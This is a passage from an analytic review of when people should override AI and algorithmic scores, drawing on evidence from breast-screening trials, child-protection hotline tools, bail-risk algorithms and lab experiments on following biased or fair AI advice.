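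Overrides did much to keep false alarms down. Radiologists were told to recall nearly all of the 655 women with the highest scores, but they recalled only 38.9% (about 255). Recalling the other 400 could have raised false alarms from 772 to nearly 1,200.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused symptoms and treating those does harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main in situ type, the grade most likely to be harmless.

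Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, are a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. That is 12% fewer, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's preset limit was a 20% increase, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. The trial is good evidence that a programme can drop nearly half its readings without missing many more cancers, but it has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers.

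Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The difference in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because the 76 extra detections would have lifted sensitivity to about 78% even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355, although randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number. The extra 65 must be some mixture of cancers that would have been found later, cancers that would never have been found, and chance.

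Results from the next screening round would help settle this. If AI mostly found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round.

### A second look at scans just marked normal

The German PRAIM study kept both radiologists and used AI to check their decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used AI image-viewing software from the company Vara.

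The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5% but did not show this at first. If the radiologist marked one of these scans as normal, a "safety net" alert outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

This order matters because a reader who has already reached a judgement cannot have copied it from the machine. However, the "normal" tags were visible in the worklist before anyone opened a scan, so a missing tag already gave readers a hint.

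| Step | Scans | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist marked it normal, so the prompt appeared | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 24% |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 9.1% |

The safety net found one cancer for every 11 prompts, about 15 times the rate among all the women screened, even though a radiologist had just judged each of these scans normal. It also led to 337 recalls of women without cancer. That is 1.7 for each cancer it found, compared with more than five in the group screened without AI.

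The prompts took up little time. Radiologists saw about one prompt for every 165 readings in the AI viewer, and the median reading time for scans with a prompt was 99 seconds. At that pace, they spent about 18 minutes reading these scans for each cancer found. Readers also have less reason to start dismissing prompts automatically when the prompts are rare and often right.

These counts do not show what share of the cancers in prompted scans the programme caught. Radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts, and another 536 scans did not lead to a recall after a radiologist accepted the prompt. The programme caught about 86% of the cancers if 2% of those 1,692 women had cancer, but about 55% if 10% did. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the rejected cases for two to three years.

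They also state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. Often only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other might have flagged some of these scans without it. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were in situ, and some of those might never have caused harm.

### Radiologists who chose their own group

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, rather than having scans assigned at random. Some used the AI viewer to read all the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because for some of the study the AI viewer could not zoom in on all four images together. As a result, the comparison group received more than its share of difficult scans.

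Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to correct for this. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
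| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers tested their method by looking for an effect where there should have been none. They found a difference of 0.8%, with an uncertainty range of about −10% to +12%, so the method could still be off by several percent.

The safety-net counts are more convincing because they compare a radiologist's decisions before and after the prompt on the same scan. The 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. But more than half of that gain was in situ cancer, and the increase in invasive cancer was small enough to be due to chance.

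The "normal" tags may also have made some radiologists less careful. Radiologists found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 2.3 of every 10,000 in the other group. They might have missed cancers because the tag reassured them, or they might have moved the scans that worried them to their usual viewer. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could also explain the difference.

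A programme could go further and leave the tagged scans unread. In the AI group, this would have missed 20 cancers among 154,891 women and avoided 1,905 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Whether finding one cancer in about 7,700 women justifies two radiologists' time depends partly on what else they could be doing.

### Learning when to defer

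MASAI and PRAIM used cut-offs that people had set in advance. CoDoC, a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2023, instead learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to leave the decision to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, an earlier version of the published paper, describe how it works:

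1. The developers collect past scans for which they know the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease.
2. For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. The developers choose a number λ between 0 and 1, and CoDoC looks for the rule that maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. A λ near 1 puts nearly all the weight on finding disease.
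4. CoDoC sends new scans to clinicians if their scores fall in a range where clinicians did better by that measure. The AI decides the rest.

For example, take 1,000 past scans with middling scores, ten of which showed cancer. The AI called them all normal and so missed all ten. Radiologists found six of the cancers but also recalled 50 healthy women. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the AI's mistakes cost 200 and the radiologists' cost 130, so such scans should go to radiologists. If a missed cancer counts as much as five false alarms, the costs are 50 and 70, and the AI should decide. (These numbers are invented.)

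The second step can easily go wrong because cancers are so rare. CoDoC's British training set had 12,169 scans but only 243 cancers, so a narrow range of scores might contain only one or two cancers, and a rule based on them would mostly reflect chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates using data from neighbouring scores.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past scans from 25,856 British women. Compared with double reading, they report 25% fewer false positives with no loss of detection and 66% less work for clinicians. However, their table gives a specificity of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, which implies a reduction in false positives closer to 20%. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule based on the AI's confidence could have helped significantly. Learned deferral works only if the AI's confidence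 score helps predict when the AI is likely to be wrong.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings in this work as hypothetical. The clinicians' decisions came from old records of them reading a normal mix of scans. Radiologists might read scans differently if they received only the ones that were hard for an AI.

Other researchers have since tried related designs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a model that chooses between AI and radiologist when staging liver scarring cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* used past mammograms to test several ways of settling uncertain cases. Combining the radiologist's and the AI's decisions raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.88. Neither result shows what would happen to patients if a service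 used such a rule to decide who reads their scans.

### Bad advice and good advice ignored

In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions from a simulated AI misled even very experienced radiologists. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, also reports that moderately experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow it.

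The gap between readers' results with right and wrong suggestions includes the benefit of good advice, so it overstates how much worse they did with bad advice than with none. Readers may also be more easily swayed when rating suspicion on a scale than when deciding whether to recall a woman or clear her. Still, other findings also suggest that wrong advice harms readers' decisions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates cut the share of correct management decisions by trainee radiologists from 84.0% to 67.3%.

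The safety net avoids much of this problem by giving its advice late and only when its assessment differs from the radiologist's. In Dratsch's study, by contrast, radiologists received a suggestion for every scan, whether or not it was correct. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half the prompts, so they were clearly not simply following the software.

Radiologists can also be too sceptical. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of two human readers with Google's AI on past scans from 45,602 women in London. Pairs drawn from 22 National Health Service (NHS) readers then arbitrated under each centre's usual rules, mostly where the human and the AI disagreed. They spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within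 about three years.

Most of these were cancers that the original screening had missed. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the women who later had interval cancers. After arbitration, the figure was 9%, compared with 6% for two human readers. Human review at arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's potential for earlier detection.

Many of these overrides were reasonable given what the readers could see. Experts had located the cancer in 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who found nothing there was right about that spot. In another 24, however, the AI had marked only the cancer. Most of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could use and the AI could not. Comparing old and new images normally helps, but a cancer that has barely changed in three years can look harmless.

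Simulations that leave out human decisions can therefore overestimate the benefit of AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that a human reader and the same AI would together flag 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and miss 40 that the two readers found. This estimate doesn't include arbitration, the stage at which Warren's readers dismissed most of the early cancers.

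### Why escalation does better here

A radiologist who receives a prompt can look at the outlined area and judge it. The physicians who had to decide whether to hand over a Chinese translation could not read it, so they could not check whether a warning was right. A radiologist's skill is also separate from the software's, which makes a second opinion valuable. Two readers who each miss 30% of cancers would together miss only 9% if their misses were unrelated, but still 30% if they missed the same ones.

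Radiologists also benefit from frequent practice. Eleven of the 16 in MASAI read more than 5,000 scans a year, which at six cancers per 1,000 means about 30 cancers each. An interpreter checking translations in a rare language might not see 30 harmful errors in several years.

Radiologists also learn how their decisions turned out, but they find out about some mistakes much sooner than others. In Germany, tests on recalled women without cancer are usually complete within two weeks, so a radiologist who accepts a bad prompt soon finds out, while one who rejects a good prompt may not hear for two or three years, if at all. Radiologists could therefore come to reject too many prompts. A programme could counter this by sending each radiologist the later diagnoses of women whose prompts they rejected.

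Some evidence suggests that readers change as they get used to AI. In MASAI, detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall. Calculated using the interim rates in *Augmentation or erosion?*, detection among the remaining women was about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and to trust it more.

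Learning can't be the whole explanation, because the rate without AI fell from 5.1 to 4.5. The same radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so chance probably widened the gap. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives a reason to keep monitoring, because when trainees' confidence changed after seeing the AI's output but their rating didn't, they mostly said they had trusted the AI over their own judgement.

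### Keeping the cut-off in the right place

All these designs depend on a cut-off, and one that works well can stop working well. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on 9,266 scans at 12 NHS screening sites without affecting anyone's care. They had set the cut-offs using scans from about 2016, but the test began in late 2023. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

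After about two weeks, the team raised the cut-offs. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, meeting the target of staying within two percentage points of the human reader's rate. At the second service it was still 10%, more than five points above the human rate. Newer equipment was one likely cause. In older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an earlier model by the same manufacturer.

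The researchers used the recall rate because they could see it immediately. It is a rough guide, since a falling rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers. Counting cancers is more informative but much slower. The two services found 73 cancers, or about nine a week, and chance alone would make the weekly count vary between roughly 4 and 15. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the AI with human readers in a single group, such as an ethnic group, would take 10,000 to 15,000 scans.

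Using fewer readers makes monitoring harder still. Under double reading, every disagreement between two radiologists is a possible sign of a mistake, but in MASAI only about 8% of the AI group's scans had two readers. If nobody reads the scans tagged normal, that check disappears for them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists report a random sample of such scans. In breast screening, the sample would have to be very large. At the rate PRAIM's radiologists found cancer in scans tagged normal, a sample of 10,000 would have about a one-in-four chance of containing no cancer that they would detect.

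Software updates also move the cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on Norwegian scans with known outcomes. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would reduce the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. It made almost no difference for interval cancers; both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them.

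Vara's AI models changed three times during PRAIM, so a programme may face this question every few months. The programme can answer much of it in advance by running each new version on its archive of mammograms, where it already knows which women had cancer. A new mammography machine is harder to prepare for, because the archive contains no images from it.

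## Overriding risk scores in child protection and bail decisions

Child-protection agencies and bail courts learn much less about their mistakes than breast screening programmes do, because a decision can prevent the event that would have shown whether it was right. For example, a court that jails a defendant before trial cannot find out whether they would have missed a court date if released. Researchers have had to rely on a software fault, randomised trials and comparisons between judges to test whether people improve on a risk score by overriding it.

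### What the Allegheny tool scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when somebody alleges abuse, so staff don't use the tool in those cases. Staff have discretion over other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These make up about 82% of referrals, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023).

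De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the original version worked:

1. A call worker takes the report and can look up the family in county records.
2. The software draws on the same records, including past child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimates each child's chance of removal from home, and another the chance of a further report to the hotline.
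3. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The worker sees a single number, the highest score that any child in the report received from either model.
5. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says that the tool predicts foster care placement, which depends partly on what officials notice and decide. The score does not directly measure harm, because a child can suffer harm without being removed from home. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, nevertheless describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

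That page still described the tool as in use in October 2026. The county replaced the first version in December 2018, and the page does not say whether the supervisor rule still applies in its original form. The tool has prompted a federal inquiry into disability discrimination. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from a campaigning group, reports that the inquiry began in 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive tools in other child-welfare agencies.

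### A fault that showed workers the wrong score

For part of the tool's first years, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the models could score a family with several past investigations as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers saw. Most of the differences were small, but some moved a case across the mandatory threshold.

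The researchers studied 11,802 referrals made between August 2016 and December 2017, leaving out those where workers had no choice. The fault let them see how staff responded to false scores about real children, which no ethics board would have allowed them to test deliberately.

| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
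| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases shown a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the false mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a case should have had a mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw. They showed little sign of noticing overestimates outside the top range.

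These results do not prove that workers recognised an error, because someone who ignored the score and judged each case on the call and the records would also seem to correct it. But workers did not ignore the score altogether. Among cases whose correct score met the mandatory threshold, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. They seem to have given some weight to the score and enough to other evidence to limit the damage when the score was wrong.

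Even the correct score is only a prediction, so a worker who departs from a wrong score may still make the wrong decision. Investigators' findings offer a partial check on workers' decisions. Among the cases that workers sent for investigation after seeing a score of 11 to 15, the agency provided services in more than half of those where the score shown was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers had therefore picked out families whom investigators also thought needed help.

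De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still open the original records, which were correct, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. The second advantage will fade as these workers leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without it. Following a good score closely is not wrong in itself, but it leaves less protection if the database breaks again.

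### Overrides and racial disparity

Cheng and colleagues asked whether workers' overrides widened or narrowed the gap between the tool's effects on Black and white families. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with corrected data from the county.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
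|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The hypothetical policy would investigate every child in the tool's high-risk band, which is 58% of children. Workers investigated about 47%, so the two policies differ in scale as well as in whom they select. The difference in scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap was still 11.7 points for the mandatory label, which covered only 26% of children.

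A smaller gap is not proof of better decisions, because good and bad overrides can produce the same investigation rates. Workers may have recognised that past contact with public agencies made some Black families look riskier than they were. They may also have left some Black children without a visit they needed.

In their first analysis of accuracy, Stapleton and colleagues found that the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, workers were right for 50.4% and the score alone for 48.4%, so the team withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. They also point out that they judged accuracy by the outcome the tool predicts, which is not what workers are trying to predict, and that an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

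Other researchers have compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County's summary reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% in one evaluation, which was not statistically significant, and by 46% in another, which was. Rittenhouse (2026), the published version of the second evaluation, also found smaller gaps in removals from home. The 32% and 46% reductions look much larger than the table's change from 7.8 to 7.1 points, at least partly because the county's evaluators adjusted for children's characteristics and risk scores, while the table gives raw rates. The data from after the tool's introduction also cover different years, 2019 to 2021 in the evaluations and 2016 to 2018 in the table. Workers with the tool could well have produced smaller disparities than either workers or the score alone.

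### Trials that followed the children

Randomised trials give better evidence on whether staff who can overrule a score make good use of it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met each morning to choose which reports to investigate. For a random part of the sample of 4,681, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20. They did not have to follow the score or explain an override.

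Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. Hospital records are a useful measure because they exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. Most of these tools predict foster care, which usually follows an investigation, so it is a poor measure of what happened to children nobody visited.

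The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores, so they were not following the score. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The score estimates how much risk a child faces, but the team has to decide how much difference a visit would make. For example, a family with a long record and a high score may gain little from a sixth visit, while a family with a low score may urgently need a visit because a violent partner has just moved in.

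Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams who used it. This estimate is less certain than the main result because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. The county's 2023 summary lists the trial's reduction in hospitalisation disparities as statistically significant, but the reduction was not significant in the later version of the paper.

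*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no sign that access widened racial disparities. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors did act on high scores, so discretion and a score seem able to work together in more than one way.

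Staff can also use discretion to avoid thinking about the score. Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers disregarded middling scores. When an extreme score conflicted with their own view, they explained the conflict away, for instance by saying that the algorithm relied too much on the past. That criticism is often fair, but if staff raise it only when they already disagree with the score, the score will seldom change a mistaken decision.

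### The outcomes that jail hides

Judges who set bail decide which defendants can go home before trial. In many places they see a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Their overrides of the score are hard to check because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective-labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released. Ten of those 70 misbehaved. The judge kept the other ten in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 12.5% if all ten had behaved and 25% if none had. Because the judge's 15% falls within that range, the court's records are not enough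 to determine whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases they heard between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, and a 6 produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release.

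The method depends on the rota. Which judge hears a case is close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so all the judges see similar people. It then works like this:

1. Take all defendants at or below some risk score, and plot each judge's misconduct rate among those released against the share that the judge released.
2. Some judges release nearly all of these defendants, so few of their outcomes are hidden. Extend the line through the points to a release rate of 100%. This estimates what would happen if the court released everybody at or below that score.
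3. Repeat this for other cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people gets the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that higher release rate. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently does better or worse. In symbols, the measure is

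ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

and a positive number means that the judge's overrides raised misconduct.

### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges (uncertainty range about 41% to 97%) did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

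Judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%. The estimated rate if the court had released everybody was 14.7%. Total misconduct would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, but the 17 people whom judges held would have accounted for only about 1.5 of those cases, a rate of roughly 9%. The estimate is imprecise, and the detained defendants could have been as risky as the released ones, but there is no sign that the judges reliably identified the dangerous people.

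The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm, though the uncertainty range for that share runs from almost none to about 22%. Luck is unlikely to explain all the differences between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second.

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into two groups. They counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm. This generous definition probably includes some judges who did slightly worse, but the group's average misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The other judges' average was 3.5 points above it.

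Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who were similar on the algorithm's inputs. The groups did not differ in experience, politics or legal training, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. Most of this information was in the report they read before a hearing of less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more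 on mental health, substance abuse and money.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set for release. They more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, the better judges would look like good predictors even if they were only choosing better conditions. That would still be a good use of discretion, but it would support changing release conditions rather than trusting judges' forecasts.

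### Following a biased AI and overruling a fair one

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether it does so in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

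One group decided alone, a second received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned the third group that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Participants who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

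Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although they would have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was the fair or the discriminatory one. Their stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. Their choices therefore reflected some of the discriminatory AI's bias, and they overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

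A smaller experiment suggests a different drawback. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' scores in a maths test. For each set of five pupils, participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the estimates they chose, and others could change them.

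Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Allowing adjustments also made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 63% of estimates, but they adjusted the worst ones slightly less often than the others (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts.

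The loss of accuracy is small, but the failure to catch large errors looks serious, because human reviewers are supposed to catch them. The design of the task partly explains this failure. Participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil as the algorithm did, and the algorithm's worst errors tend to involve pupils whose facts are misleading. If a pupil with a weak profile did very well, participants could not have known it from what was on the screen.

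### What the overriders knew

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the people involved had very different things to work with.

| Who could override | What they knew that the model did not | What anyone could learn afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline workers | The call, and correct records when the model had wrong ones | Investigators' findings, for families they visited | Overrode false mandatory labels more often than mandatory labels in general |
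| Colorado teams | The call, and recent changes in the family | Hospital admissions, for all the children | Fewer injuries than without the tool |
| Bail judges | Details in the case report | Misconduct, for released defendants only | Most did worse than the algorithm |
| Recruiters and lenders | Gender and nationality, which the fair AI ignored | No feedback during the task | Followed the fair and discriminatory AI equally |
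| Students in Zurich | Nothing about the pupil | No feedback during the task | Slightly less accurate |

An override can improve on a model's prediction only if the person knows something relevant that the model missed, or makes better use of what both know. The students had no extra facts, and the only extra facts the recruiters and lenders had when they overruled the fair AI were the two left out of it to prevent discrimination. We therefore can't infer much from either experiment about a hotline worker who has just heard a frightened teacher describe a child's injuries.

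Extra information is not enough, though, since the bail judges had some and most of them used it badly. Poor feedback probably contributes. Judges never find out that they wrongly jailed somebody, and they may not find out about a wrongful release, because a different judge usually hears the new case. They do hear about other people's dramatic failures, and the weaker judges reacted by detaining people who posed little risk. The professionals in the Commission's experiment also complained about the lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

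The studies also measure success against different standards. The Colorado trial compares teams that have a tool with teams that do not. Angelova and colleagues compare judges with an algorithm, which does not show whether the judges would have done even worse without a score. Bail law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a prediction of misconduct is a fair test of their work. Child-protection staff have wider aims, so a decision that looks wrong against a prediction of foster care may still be right for the child.

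An override rate doesn't measure any of this. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 83 of 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten people the algorithm would jail and jails ten it would release. If the ten released each have a 30% chance of misconduct and the ten jailed each have a 10% chance, the overrides add two cases on average, raising the misconduct rate among those released by 2.4 percentage points. If the risks are reversed, the same number of overrides removes two cases.

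Override rates also respond to pressures unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Albright's study of bail decisions, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

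### Discretion for reasons other than accuracy

Some arguments for letting people overrule a score don't depend on people predicting more accurately than the score does. A score predicts one outcome, and somebody has to weigh it against others. The Colorado teams considered whether a visit would help, what the law allowed them to do next and whether they were watching some communities too closely. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly point out that hotline staff may trust the score as a measure of risk and still think something else matters more in a particular case.

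Human discretion can also limit the harm from technical faults. The fault in Allegheny's system went unnoticed for some time, and an automatic rule would have applied every wrong score. Even if a person's decisions are usually slightly worse than the model's, that person may still be worth having for when the database returns zeros, provided they can see the original records and still read them routinely.

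The most common argument for keeping a person involved concerns responsibility. Sele and Chugunova note that lawmakers want this partly to preserve human agency and accountability. A parent facing an investigation can ask a worker for reasons and correct a false assumption. Most of the Zurich participants wanted a person to monitor important algorithmic decisions, although such monitoring made predictions worse in the experiment.

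Discretion has these benefits, but it also causes harm, which seldom falls on the people exercising it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year. Someone who spends months in jail because a judge disliked their out-of-state address gains nothing from the mistake having been made by a human. It is also hard to hold people accountable for overrides if nobody records their reasons or checks what happened afterwards.

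Staff can keep their discretion and still be given a score. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's human services department, argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make around 15,000 decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". In the two child protection trials, staff who kept full discretion did better with a score than without one, which supports her argument.

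A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each, and the estimates for individual judges were still generally too noisy to rely on. Correcting particular habits is more practical. A court can tell every judge that a missing telephone number is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will return to court, and then check whether judges still jail people for it.

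## An AI check on clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics

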